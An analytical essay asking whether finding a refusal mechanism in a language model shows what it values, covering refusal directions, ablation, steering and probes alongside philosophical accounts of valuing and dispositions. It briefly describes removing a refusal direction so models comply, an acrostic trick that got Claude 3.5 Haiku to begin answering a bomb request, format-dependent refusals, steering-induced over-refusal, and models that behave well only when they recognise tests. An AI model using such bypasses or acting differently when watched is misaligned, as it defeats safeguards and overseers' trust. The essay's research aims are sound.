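# Does finding a refusal mechanism tell us what a model values?

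## What a refusal mechanism is and what might be inferred from it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI train these models to act as assistants and to decline certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside these models, have located refusal mechanisms, which are parts of a model's internal computation that cause it to decline. Whether finding one reveals anything about the model's goals or values is much less settled.

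Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia together, because mixing them produces a toxic gas. It will write an advertisement for either product on its own. Anthropic's researchers traced the refusal back through the model's computation in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. They describe a group of components that becomes active on many kinds of harmful request, and downstream components that lead the model to refuse.

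The argument from a refusal mechanism to a model's values combines several claims that need different kinds of evidence: that researchers have found the part of the model that makes it refuse, that this part has to do with harm, and that the model therefore values not doing harm. The conclusion may be true of some models.

### How a model comes to refuse

Developers build an assistant in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in documents such as books, news articles, code and forum threads. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the second stage, post-training, in which developers supply dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust the model to bring the assistant's replies closer to what they want.

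Refusal is mostly a product of post-training, but the post *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that models already have some capacity to refuse after pretraining alone. The Anthropic researchers hypothesize that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, pretraining supplies many separate concepts of particular harms, and post-training then links these into a general category of harmful request, which triggers the refusal.

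### Reading and changing activations

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token passes through a series of processing stages called layers (Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google, has 28). At each layer, the model holds a long list of numbers for each token, called an activation. A direction is a fixed pattern across those numbers. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models and found a single direction in each that governs refusal.

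Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the idea. Suppose harmful requests produce the activation (5, 5) on average, and harmless requests produce (2, 1). Subtracting the second from the first gives (3, 4). Dividing by the length of that arrow, which is 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). Arditi and colleagues obtained their directions in essentially this way, by subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. With a direction in hand, a researcher can do the following:

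| Operation | Activation before | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure (harmful request) | (5, 5) | 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 | 7 |
| Measure (harmless request) | (6, −2) | 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × (−2) | 2 |
| Remove | (5, 5) | subtract 7 × (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, −0.6), which measures 0 |
| Add | (6, −2) | add 5 × (0.6, 0.8) | (9, 2), which measures 7 |

Removing a direction is called ablation, and adding one to change behaviour is called steering. After the addition in the last row, the harmless request measures the same as a typical harmful one, while everything else its activation encodes is unchanged. Steering a real model can have odd effects. In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the blog post that previewed the 2024 paper, Gemma 7B with the direction added declined to list five books about machine learning because doing so "would be unethical and potentially harmful".

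Researchers also use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict some property from an activation. In the toy case, a probe could subtract 4.5 from the measurement above and convert the result into a score between 0 and 1 with the standard logistic formula. The harmful request would score about 0.92 and the harmless one about 0.08.

An accurate probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that the rest of the model uses it. This matters when describing the model in psychological terms. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recount how two philosophers, Levinstein and Herrmann, objected to early work that used probes to identify a model's "beliefs". They argued that a state that carries information counts as a belief only if the system uses it to drive fitting behaviour. Steering is one way to check whether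 it does. *BACH-V* (2026), a paper on human values in language models, treats probing and steering as a pair, with the same direction used to read out a concept and to write it in. It is reasonable to assume that one direction can do both, but researchers have to test this for each direction.

Interpretability researchers have other tools besides directions and probes. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also lists separate models that describe activations in ordinary language, and learned features, which are patterns that a second program extracts from the model's activity. The components in the bleach and ammonia example are learned features.

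### Four claims in one inference

Written out in full, the tempting inference has four premises:

1. A structure inside the model causes it to refuse harmful requests in the cases tested (the mediation claim).
2. That structure responds to harm, and not to something else that happens to accompany it (the content claim).
3. A model with such a structure will decline to help with harm in general, including in circumstances that nobody has tested (the disposition claim).
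4. A model that behaves this way does so because it cares about people not coming to harm (the value claim).

Each premise is a stronger claim than the one before. A smoke alarm in an office building shows how each can be true while the next is false.

People stay at their desks when an alarm bell's wire is cut and file out when the bell is rung by hand, so the bell causes the evacuation. These tests don't show what normally sets it off, which could be smoke or the weekly drill. Philosophers separate the internal structure that carries a message (the vehicle) from what the message is about (the content). Williams and colleagues point out that the word "feature" in interpretability research often blurs the two.

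Refusal raises the same difficulty, because models decline for many reasons, some of them unrelated to harm. For example, when the Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no record of him. The features behind this response are active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant, and an unfamiliar name strengthens them. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals on safety grounds share a dominant direction, although what researchers extract from safety refusals transfers to knowledge refusals better than the reverse. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes geometrically different directions for different kinds of refusal, but finds that steering with any of them has much the same effect.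 So a direction that controls safety refusals may represent declining in general. In their blog post, Arditi and colleagues make no claim about what the directions represent, and allow that they may stand for "harm", "danger" or nothing that a person could interpret.

Suppose the alarm does respond only to smoke. It will still stay silent in a power cut. The content claim is true, but it would be wrong to conclude that the building will always empty in a fire.

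Claude 3.5 Haiku had a gap of this sort. It has features that respond to requests about making a bomb, and these normally lead to a refusal. The researchers hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of a four-word phrase and told the model to answer immediately. The model spelled out the word and began to answer, then stopped and refused. The bomb-making features became active only after the model had restated the request in plain words in its own response.

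*BioRefusalAudit* (2026), a small study of biosecurity prompts, reports a more drastic case. Gemma 4 E2B-IT, a compact Google model, refused 65 of 75 prompts in the usual chat format and none of the same 75 without it. The example is imperfect because none of the five models in the study cleanly separated benign prompts from hazardous ones, so it is also doubtful that their refusals tracked hazardous content. But it does show that a high refusal rate in one format may not carry over to another.

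Finally, with a backup battery and a detector in every room, the alarm would sound whenever there was smoke, but it still would not care about lives. Because it responds only to smoke, it would ring just as loudly in an empty building and would not respond to a carbon monoxide leak even if people were inside. A model could similarly be reliable in refusing whatever requests its training marked as harmful, whether or not anyone stood to get hurt.

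Williams and colleagues draw a related distinction between a proposition and the attitude a system takes to it. Believing that the house is on fire is different from intending to set it on fire, though both involve the same thought. By the same reasoning, a structure that represents harm could help a model avoid harm, but a model also needs to represent harm to write a crime novel.

The claim that "the model values not doing harm" is also ambiguous, because "the model" could mean the language model itself or the Assistant, the character whose lines it produces. Marks and colleagues think it may be fraught to attribute values to the language model but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, much as readers discuss the values of a character in a story.

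### Value language in research papers

The technical vocabulary makes it easier to slip from locating a part of a model to concluding what the model values. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) describes training a linear probe to separate text that expresses a value, such as achievement or hedonism, from text that does not. It calls the direction the probe finds a "value vector". When the researchers translated the vectors back into words, the one for achievement gave "perseverance" and the one for hedonism gave "indulge" and "treats". *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (2025) uses similar language for individual neurons.

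The decoded words are decent evidence that these directions have something to do with achievement and hedonism, but weak evidence that the model values either one. Any model needs some representation of hedonism to write a convincing hedonist, or a convincing character who rejects hedonism.

*Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) goes further by including steering. Holding a direction at a chosen strength inside Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, shifted the model's answers towards one value and away from a competing one. The paper's title describes this as reading and steering "internal priority margins". The directions clearly seem to affect the answers, but it is less clear how specific they are. In 86% of 90 comparisons, a direction for one pair of values also moved the trade-off between a different pair by more than ten points. If most of the directions move most of the trade-offs, they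 may reflect some broader tendency in how the model answers, and calling each one a "priority" claims too much.

### Why the difference matters for trust

People who decide whether to release or rely on a model worry most about situations that no test has covered. The value claim is attractive because a person who cares about not hurting others will usually extend that concern to kinds of harm that nobody warned them about. A detector, however, covers only the cases its construction allows. Someone who mistakes the mediation claim for the value claim will therefore be overconfident about untested situations, where there are no results to correct the mistake.

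Developers do make arguments about untested cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice. A model is misaligned, roughly, if it acts on aims its developers did not intend. The argument rests partly on the company's assessment of its models' alignment, and the report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Outsiders have little evidence with which to check such an argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the company's internal version of the report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight".

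If interpretability could show what a model values, it would be very useful to both sides of that exchange. The Anthropic researchers who traced the bleach and ammonia refusal hope their methods will eventually support safety audits, but they warn against overstating how ready those methods are. They think their current method would very likely miss a computation that matters for safety.

### The opposite error

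The reverse inference is just as quick. If subtracting one pattern from a model's activations stops it from refusing, this inference takes the simplicity of the mechanism as proof that the refusals never reflected a value.

A simple refusal mechanism also does not show that a model lacks values. A person's spoken "no" depends on a few nerves to the larynx, but a surgeon who cut them would learn nothing about the person's principles. Williams and colleagues make the general point with a neuron. A biologist can explain its firing by the opening and closing of ion channels, but this does not make the ion channels more real than the neuron, or the neuron more real than the organism. A lot of processing can also come before a simple last step. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, several dozen features consistently influence refusals, and they fall loosely into groups by meaning, which suggested to the researchers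 something more complicated than a single yes-or-no classifier. None of this is evidence that the model has values.

A recent search for goals shows how much the definition can matter. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) counted an internal state as a goal only if it caused behaviour, appeared before the action, allowed for different means of carrying it out, and lasted until the action was complete. The researchers gave a coding model lists of small programming tasks and found a state that represented the next task, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome. When they transplanted the state from a Python program into a C++ one, the model usually carried out the same task in the new language. But the model did not keep a single state throughout the task, and instead repeatedly worked out the goal from the instructions and the code it had written so far.

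Sen Sharma and colleagues conclude that whether this is a goal depends on the account of goals one accepts. The model doesn't meet accounts that require one state the agent keeps active throughout, but it does meet those that require only that the content be explicitly represented whenever it causes behaviour. Checking for palindromes is very different from caring about people, and the goal came from the prompt, but the accounts still give different verdicts on the same mechanism.

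## What it is to value something

Philosophers disagree about values much as they disagree about goals. Most accept that someone who values a thing tends to act, feel and think in certain ways. They disagree about whether valuing the thing is just having those tendencies or is something else inside the person that produces them.

In *Do you believe in Deep Down?*, Jahn and Beck (2023) use the example of a man called Barak to illustrate the disagreement. For years Barak is a good partner to Abby. He works through their quarrels, shares in her ups and downs, and gives weight to her needs in his decisions. Then he becomes severely depressed and almost all of this stops. If asked, he still says sincerely that he values the partnership.

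On what Jahn and Beck call the surface-account, Barak has stopped valuing it. Valuing something just is having the characteristic dispositions to a sufficient degree, where a disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way when certain conditions arise, as sugar tends to dissolve in water. On the layer-account, valuing something is having a mental state that represents it as valuable. The dispositions are effects of that state and evidence for it, so Barak may value the partnership even now. (Some would say that the depression only hides dispositions he still has, which depends on how dispositions work.)

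A refusal mechanism is an inner cause of behaviour, and not every such cause counts as a value on either account. On the surface-account, the mechanism's relevance to what the model values depends on the wider pattern of behaviour it supports, whereas on the layer-account it depends on whether the mechanism represents anything as valuable.

### Valuing, wanting and habit

People can want things that they do not value at all. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, describes a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. The player sees no worth in injuring the man, not even a small worth that other considerations outweigh, but he wants to do it anyway. For Watson, valuing something is tied to judging it good, and that judgement gives a person a reason to act.

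So "what someone most wants" can mean either what they desire most strongly or what they value most. Researchers who steer a model are measuring something like strength of desire. If adding a direction makes a model decline almost everything, the direction strongly affects its behaviour, but the squash player's urge might also strongly affect behaviour without reflecting what the player values.

Watson also argues that we can't tell from the content of a want whether it reflects a value. Someone may want to eat because they are hungry, because they enjoy eating, or because they think they ought to be well nourished. The want has the same object each time but differs in its source, or in its role among the person's other desires and ends. If Watson is right, even proving the content claim would not settle the value claim, because researchers would still need to find out why the model avoids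 harm.

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, draws a distinction that others have used to explain valuing. A first-order desire is a desire to do something or not to do it. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving to understand them better. The physician has a second-order desire to want the drug, but he does not yet want to take it. If the craving comes, he wants it to go unsatisfied, and he might even arrange things so that he couldn't take the drug.

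The philosopher David Lewis later proposed that valuing something is desiring to desire it. Frankfurt's physician looks like a counterexample, since he wants to want the drug but surely doesn't value taking it. Lewis's proposal still makes clear what to look for in a model. A refusal mechanism would be at most a first-order desire, one that moves the model to decline. Evidence of a value would have to include a further state directed at that desire, such as one that led the model to keep its reluctance to cause harm when offered a chance to lose it. Frankfurt's case is also a reason not to rely on the further state alone, since a model could endorse being harmless without harmlessness having much effect on what it does.

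Habits and compulsions raise a similar problem. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses Chris Heathwood's distinction between being disposed to pursue something and being genuinely attracted to it. It mentions a case from Warren Quinn, who imagines a strange state that makes him turn on any radio he sees is off. The paper suggests that one way to apply the distinction to AI is to count an agent as genuinely attracted to an action only if it arrives at the action by reasoning towards its basic goals, which would rule out rote habit.

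A mechanism that detects a certain kind of request and produces a refusal, regardless of what else the model has worked out, is uncomfortably similar to Quinn's radio case. But the suggested test seems too strict. An honest person might return a dropped wallet out of habit, without thinking, and that habit is still part of their honesty. A fairer test is whether reasons could change the habit. The honest person would hesitate if they learned that the man who dropped the wallet had just stolen it. If a refusal mechanism responded similarly to new information about who might get hurt, it would be much less like the radio case.

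### Valuing as a pattern of acting and reacting

Dispositionalists accept the surface account. On their best-known definition, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote from Robert Stalnaker, an agent desires something if it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. Dispositionalists likewise define belief in terms of acting in ways that would satisfy one's desires. So nobody can infer a desire from behaviour without assuming something about the agent's beliefs.

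Suppose a nurse asks a model for the lethal dose of a sedative, and the model refuses. If the model believes the answer would help someone poison a patient, a desire that nobody gets hurt and a desire never to discuss lethal doses explain the refusal equally well. To separate these explanations, one has to change the model's beliefs. The nurse could explain that a patient has already taken too much and that she needs the figure to decide on treatment. If the model believes her, a desire that nobody gets hurt should lead it to answer, while a desire to avoid the topic should still lead it to refuse. If the refusal mechanism stayed active even though the model believed her, that would count against the first explanation.

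Schwitzgebel (2024) uses a much longer list of dispositions in *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing*. For example, he wants his daughter to do well in school. He is disposed to encourage her, to leave her alone while she does her homework, to feel disappointed when she fails, and to reject plans that conflict with her education. To have the desire is to fit this profile closely enough, other things being equal, much as an extravert is someone who fits the profile of an extravert. Schwitzgebel thinks valuing is the same sort of thing as desiring, though "valuing" sounds more long-term and closer to intellectual endorsement.

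On this view, internal mechanisms matter only because they support the profile. Aliens with a completely different cognitive architecture would have desires if and only if they fitted it. Likewise, a refusal mechanism is evidence of a value to the extent that it helps produce the whole profile, and refusing is a small part of any plausible profile for valuing people's safety. A model with that value should also point out a dangerous dosing error in a spreadsheet it was only asked to format, and prefer the safer of two plans when nobody has mentioned safety.

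If a mechanism governed refusals and nothing similar showed up elsewhere, that would be evidence against the model having the value. Jahn and Beck doubt that any one subsystem of an agent could underlie all the dispositions that valuing involves. If they are right, a single direction in a model's activations could not account for a value by itself.

Schwitzgebel's account also allows for cases in between. The standard example is a teacher who sincerely says that girls and boys are equally good at mathematics but consistently underestimates the girls in her class. It isn't quite right to say that she believes they are equally good, or that she doesn't. It may likewise be a mistake to ask for a yes or no on whether a model values safety if it reliably refuses dangerous requests in one format and answers them in another, since it may also be a case in between.

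Conscious feelings are on Schwitzgebel's list too. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that his view still allows AI systems without conscious experience to be borderline believers, if they have the right dispositions to act and think. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also doubt that feelings belong on the list, since someone could act from duty without taking any pleasure in it.

### Valuing as an inner representation

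Representationalists think that to desire something is to have an internal state that represents it and has the right effects. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote three conditions from Jerry Fodor: the states must have meanings that can be evaluated, for instance as true or false; they must have causal powers; and commonsense generalisations about belief and desire, such as that people try to get what they want, must be largely true of them. The layer-account of valuing adds that the state must represent its object as valuable. Some philosophers take this state to be a belief, which for Michael Smith is the belief that one has reason to act in a certain way, and others take it to be a kind of desire.

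Interpretability has the most to offer on the representationalist account. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) expect representationalists to find it easier than their rivals to work out whether language models have beliefs and desires. Behavioural evidence is thinner for models than for humans, but researchers have complete access to models' internals.

They still need a way to decide what an internal state represents. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, explains that many theories rely on one or both of two principles. According to the information principle, a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions, perhaps those of training. According to the use principle, if a state drives behaviour directed at something, it represents that thing. Probing is a natural way to apply the information principle,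 and steering is a natural way to apply the use principle.

The principles may give different answers when applied to a refusal direction. A direction that becomes active on harmful requests carries the information that a request is harmful, and it causes the model to decline. Neither of these is the evaluation that harm is bad, which the layer-account requires. A representationalist could reply that a state which detects harm and steers the system away from it represents harm as something to avoid. That position is reasonable, but it requires very little for a system to value something. Chalmers accepts that a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees, in a broad sense of "goal" that doesn't require a mind. Few people would be reassured to learn that a model cares about human life only in the sense that a thermostat has a goal.

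We can know which concepts are active in a system without knowing what thought it has, let alone its attitude to that thought. In Chalmers's example, the concepts *kill* and *humans* could both be active whether a system represents that it should kill humans or that it should not. Some internal features may not be concepts at all. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model is being sycophantic. Chalmers observes that a system can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so the feature may reflect a trait of the model rather than something it represents. A refusal feature could likewise indicate that the model is refusing, without the refusal being based on any view about harm.

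Values, like beliefs, also last while they are inactive. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep. Chalmers suggests that in a neural network, lasting attitudes would be in the weights, the fixed numbers set during training, while activations would encode currently active attitudes. A refusal direction is a pattern in activations, so its appearance would be at most an episode of valuing, like a pang of concern. The value would lie in whatever makes such episodes recur from one conversation to the next.

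For a representationalist, good evidence would be a state that represents harm to people as bad, or as a reason against an action, and that the model uses when it gives advice and makes plans as well as when it refuses. The evidence would be stronger if changing that state changed the model's advice, plans and refusals together. If the mechanism only detected certain requests and triggered a refusal, with no evaluation in between, that would be evidence against the model having the value.

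Defenders of the layer-account can also treat Barak's sincere assertion as sufficient evidence that he still has the relevant state. A language model's assertion is much weaker evidence, because developers train models on how to talk about themselves. Chalmers also cites findings that models often give false accounts of why they produced an answer.

### Valuing as the best interpretation

According to interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, an agent has certain beliefs and desires if its behaviour as a whole makes sense as rational in light of them. Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour this approach predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". On the same view of values, a model has whatever values the best overall interpretation of its behaviour assigns to it.

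Davidson's interpreter works only from behaviour, so finding a refusal mechanism doesn't directly affect the interpretation. On this view, two models that would behave identically in all circumstances have the same values, even if one refuses through a single direction and the other through thousands of interacting parts. Chalmers contrasts this with Lewis's version, in which the interpreter tries to work out the beliefs and desires of a man called Karl from all the physical facts about him. Because those facts include internal ones, a refusal mechanism is one more fact that Lewis's interpretation has to fit, and it could help to choose between interpretations that fit the behaviour equally well.

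Interpretationists need a way to deny that thermometers have beliefs. Dennett's answer, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report it, is that a system has beliefs and desires only if attributing them explains it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. The claim that a model values something can be tested in the same way. If "it declines whenever this direction is strong" predicts everything that "it cares about people" predicts, then talk of caring adds nothing. If caring also predicts what the model does in situations where the direction plays no part, such as whether it volunteers a warning, then the interpretation is worth having.

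The main objection to interpretationism is that there may be no single best interpretation. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents? (2026)* applies to AI W. V. Quine and Davidson's argument that several incompatible sets of attitudes can satisfy every constraint on interpretation equally well. A model's refusals might express concern for people, loyalty to its developer's rules or a wish to avoid disapproval, and each could explain the same behaviour if combined with suitable beliefs. The paper concludes that one must either reject interpretationism or find constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

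For decisions about safety, this objection may matter less than it seems. If two interpretations predict the same behaviour in every possible situation, someone deciding whether to release a model can accept not knowing which is correct. The danger arises when two interpretations agree on every test so far but predict different behaviour on a test that nobody has run.

### A mechanism as part of a value

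More modestly, a refusal mechanism could be part of a value without being the whole of it. Samuel Scheffler's influential account of valuing, which Jahn and Beck describe, allows for this. In his view, valuing something involves at least believing that it is good or worthy, being susceptible to various emotions about it, being disposed to regard those emotions as appropriate, and being disposed to treat considerations about it as reasons for action.

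A refusal mechanism could belong to the last of these. It would then be like a parent's habit of always checking the straps on a child's car seat. The habit is only part of how the parent values the child, and a parent who bought a car that checked the straps automatically would not love the child any less. A taxi driver might have the same habit because the law requires it, so the habit alone doesn't distinguish the parent from the driver.

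So even the modest claim needs evidence from outside the mechanism. The claim would have more support if the assessment of harm that leads a model to refuse also affected its advice and plans, but it would count against the claim if the mechanism worked in isolation, like the driver's habit.

The emotional elements of Scheffler's account are harder for a model to satisfy. Jahn and Beck note that one could deny that a person values something if they lack a whole class of the relevant dispositions, such as all the emotional ones. A model without emotions might therefore have something that affects its deliberation much as valuing would but falls short of valuing in other ways. Whether to call that a value depends partly on how we choose to use the word.

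### Applying the accounts to language models

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply most of these accounts to what they call language agents, which are programs that wrap a language model in a system for storing observations, goals and plans as ordinary text. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town built by Park and colleagues in 2023. One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like and worked their answers into its plans.

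A dispositionalist can point to this pattern of behaviour. An interpretationist can say that the agent's conversations would be hard to explain without the party. A representationalist can point to the sentence in the agent's files, which has a clear meaning and directly affects what the agent does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such agents can have beliefs and desires according to a wide range of theories. They allow an exception for the theory that defines mental states by the details of human psychology.

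The argument is persuasive for Smallville but doesn't apply well to refusal. The party goal is written in English, so there is little doubt about its content, whereas people disagree about what a refusal direction represents. The argument is also about desire, so it leaves open whether an agent judges its party to be worth having, as Watson's account of valuing requires.

Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world, but they leave open whether models have stable enough dispositions to count as having beliefs and desires. Their most serious worry is that a small change in the wording of a prompt can produce very different behaviour, which makes it hard to see the behaviour as serving a unified goal. They offer two possible replies. Each conversation may create a separate agent with its own goal, such as winning at chess or writing a poem,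 or there may be a stable goal behind all the behaviour, such as pleasing the user.

Refusals do not fit well with either reply. If every conversation creates a new agent, then a refusal mechanism that operates in all of them is either a value these agents share or a constraint on how they pursue their goals. And a goal of pleasing the user does not explain why a model would refuse the user's request.

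Goldstein and Levinstein also observe that agents built on language models, such as those that write software, get their goals from the user's instructions, so any desires we attribute to them depend on those instructions. In this respect, refusals are better candidates for a model's own values than most of what it does, because they go against what the user asked for. The fact that developers trained the model to refuse matters less than the kind of tendency the training produced, since people also acquire many of their values from their upbringing. Goldstein and Levinstein cite Raphaël Millière's argument that current methods create shallow tendencies that vary with the prompt, rather than genuine deliberation about what to do. If that is true of refusal, then refusal fits Watson's account of valuing poorly.

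### Logging a model's attitudes

Chalmers wants researchers to study a system's attitudes directly, an approach he calls propositional interpretability. Its central challenge is to build a "thought log", a running record of what a system believes, wants and intends. His example is a chess program whose log would list the goal of winning, a judgement that a certain queen move will probably win, the resulting goal of making that move, and the move itself.

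A log of this kind would contain what the discovery of a refusal mechanism leaves out. Here are two possible logs for the model that refused to give the nurse a lethal dose:

| Entry | Model that wants people to be safe | Model that avoids a topic |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | This answer would help someone poison a patient | This question is about lethal doses |
| Goal | Nobody is poisoned | I never discuss lethal doses |
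| Action | Decline | Decline |

In either model, researchers could find a direction that is active on the request and causes the refusal. The mediation claim would be true of both models, though only one has a goal that concerns people.

No existing method produces such a log. Chalmers thinks probes work best for belief-like states, because researchers can train a probe on whether a proposition is true, such as whether a square on a game board holds a black piece. It isn't obvious how to train a probe for goals without independent information about what the goals are. Learned features reveal concepts better than they reveal whole propositions. If the indeterminacy objection is correct, there may be no unique log to recover, because its entries would depend partly on the interpreter's choices.

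### Doing without values

Because so much is in dispute, a behaviourist about AI would stop talking about a model's values and talk only about what training rewarded and what the model does. The behaviourist argues that no experiment could distinguish a model that truly cares about people from one that behaves in every way as if it did. People may also be inclined to deny that a machine cares simply because they can see how it works, while they can't see how their own caring works. Talking only about training and behaviour has some merit, since it replaces a vague question with predictions that people can check.

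A record of past behaviour doesn't settle what a model will do in a new situation, since the logs in the table support different generalisations from the same refusal. Deception makes the problem worse, because if a model behaves well only because it expects someone to be watching, its behaviour under observation is a poor guide to what it does unobserved. A behaviourist who looks inside the model for a hidden aim is talking about goals again.

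Chalmers accepts that an AI system's algorithm could in principle explain everything the system does, and that such explanations will often predict its behaviour better than explanations in terms of beliefs and desires. But he thinks they would be hard for humans to understand, would leave out why the system acted as it did, and would miss generalisations. He is defending attitudes as a useful level of description that can be used alongside others.

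A list of attitudes can also leave out how they depend on one another, which matters for prediction. Suppose two models both want people to be safe and both want to avoid discussing lethal doses. In one, the reluctance to discuss doses depends on the concern for safety. In the other, training instilled the two goals separately. A simple log would have the same entries for both models. But if the nurse convinced them that the figure would save her patient, the first should lose its reluctance, while the second would have two conflicting goals and might still refuse. Chalmers proposes an extended log that would record which attitudes support which others. To fill it in, researchers would have to find out how the goals are connected inside the model.

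## How a disposition relates to the mechanism beneath it

A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if someone did. This fragility is a disposition, and whatever explains it, such as the way the glass's molecules bond, is its causal base. A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is also a disposition, and researchers who look for a refusal mechanism are looking for part of its causal base. To infer a value from that mechanism, we first need to know how much a causal base reveals about its disposition.

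### Causal bases

In *Three theses about dispositions* (1982), Prior, Pargetter and Jackson argue that every disposition has a causal base, that the disposition and its base are distinct, and that dispositions do not themselves cause anything. Their definition of a causal base, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), is roughly a property or combination of properties that, together with the right stimulus, is enough to cause the characteristic response. The glass's bonding and a hard knock, for example, are together enough to break it.

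A refusal direction doesn't meet this definition by itself. It becomes active only after a harmful request arrives, so it is a step between the stimulus and the response, more like a crack spreading through the glass than like the bonding. The base of the disposition to refuse must include the lasting structure in the model's weights that activates the direction on some requests and turns that activation into a refusal. When researchers ablate the direction and the model complies, they learn that this step was needed, but not what starts the process.

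Prior and her colleagues distinguish dispositions from their bases mainly because one disposition can have many bases. Some things are fragile because their atoms are arranged irregularly, and others because the bonds between their molecules are weak. If fragility were identical to each of these properties, the properties would have to be identical to each other, and they aren't. Some philosophers instead identify a particular thing's fragility with its base. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis (1997) points out that what we would normally call one disposition then becomes different properties in different things. For a model's values the choice hardly matters, since both sides accept that different structures can play the same role.

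Two models could refuse harmful requests equally reliably and have very different internals. If researchers looked for a familiar refusal direction in a new model and didn't find one, they would have little reason to conclude that the model would comply. There might not even be a single mechanism to find. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent could use this pattern to predict the program's play, even if each of these moves came from a fresh search and nothing inside the program represented discovered attacks in general. If a model cared about people's safety, its concern could be spread out in a similar way.

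Lewis also imagines a glass whose fragility has one base while it is untouched and another from the moment someone strikes it. The glass would break, as one would predict, but because of the second base. A model might likewise refuse through one mechanism when it answers straight away and through another when it reasons at length first. Someone who had studied only the first mechanism could correctly predict that the model would refuse after reasoning, but be wrong about which mechanism caused the refusal.

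The third thesis, that dispositions cause nothing, recalls Molière's joke that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", or power to cause sleep. Saying that a model refuses because it is disposed to refuse explains just as little. "It refuses because it cares about people" explains more, even if valuing is itself a pattern of dispositions, as dispositionalists think. Caring is a much broader pattern than refusing, so the explanation also implies predictions about other behaviour, which could turn out to be wrong.

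### One structure, different dispositions

The same structure can also give a thing different dispositions in different surroundings. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker considers a key that opens his front door. If he replaces the lock with one of another kind, the key can no longer open his door, although the key itself hasn't changed. One reply is that the key's real disposition is to open locks of a certain type, and that it still has this disposition. Jennifer McKitrick argues against this reply. Her other examples of dispositions that depend on a thing's surroundings, listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, include weight, visibility and vulnerability.

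The effect of a structure inside a model depends partly on the rest of the model. Suppose a structure becomes active whenever a plan would injure someone. In an assistant, it might feed into refusals. If someone retrained the model to plan attacks, the same structure could help it pick the plan that injures the most people. A researcher who examined only the structure would see no difference between the two models.

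A model's surroundings also include whatever people connect it to. A mechanism that makes a model decline to act usually prevents harm in a chat window, where the worst result is often an unanswered question. If the model paged doctors in a hospital, the same mechanism could leave a patient without help. "Disposed to decline" might describe the model in both settings, but whether it is "disposed to prevent harm" would depend on the setting, just as whether a key was disposed to open Shoemaker's front door depended on the old lock being there.

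### Finks, masks and mimics

The obvious definition of a disposition is a conditional. A thing is disposed to respond to a stimulus in a certain way if and only if it would respond that way if it met the stimulus. Many refusal tests rely on something like this, since evaluators send a model harmful requests and record whether it declines. Philosophers have found three kinds of case in which the definition seems to give the wrong answer.

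C. B. Martin imagined a dead electrical wire connected to a device he called an electro-fink, which makes the wire live when it detects that a conductor is about to touch it. The wire is dead when left alone, but anyone who tests it will find a current. The device can also run in reverse, so that a live wire goes dead whenever something touches it. Lewis notes that a fast circuit breaker is enough for this version. In general, a fink adds or removes a disposition exactly when it would be tested. A model that became cautious only when it recognised a safety test would resemble the dead wire. Its evaluators would see it refuse every time and would be wrong about how it behaves outside tests.

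A mask leaves the disposition in place but blocks the response. Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird give the example of a fragile glass in protective packing, which would survive a blow but which most people would still call fragile. Bird calls masks antidotes, because an antidote can stop arsenic from killing someone without making the arsenic less poisonous. A prompt might mask a model's disposition to refuse by distracting the model from the purpose of a request.

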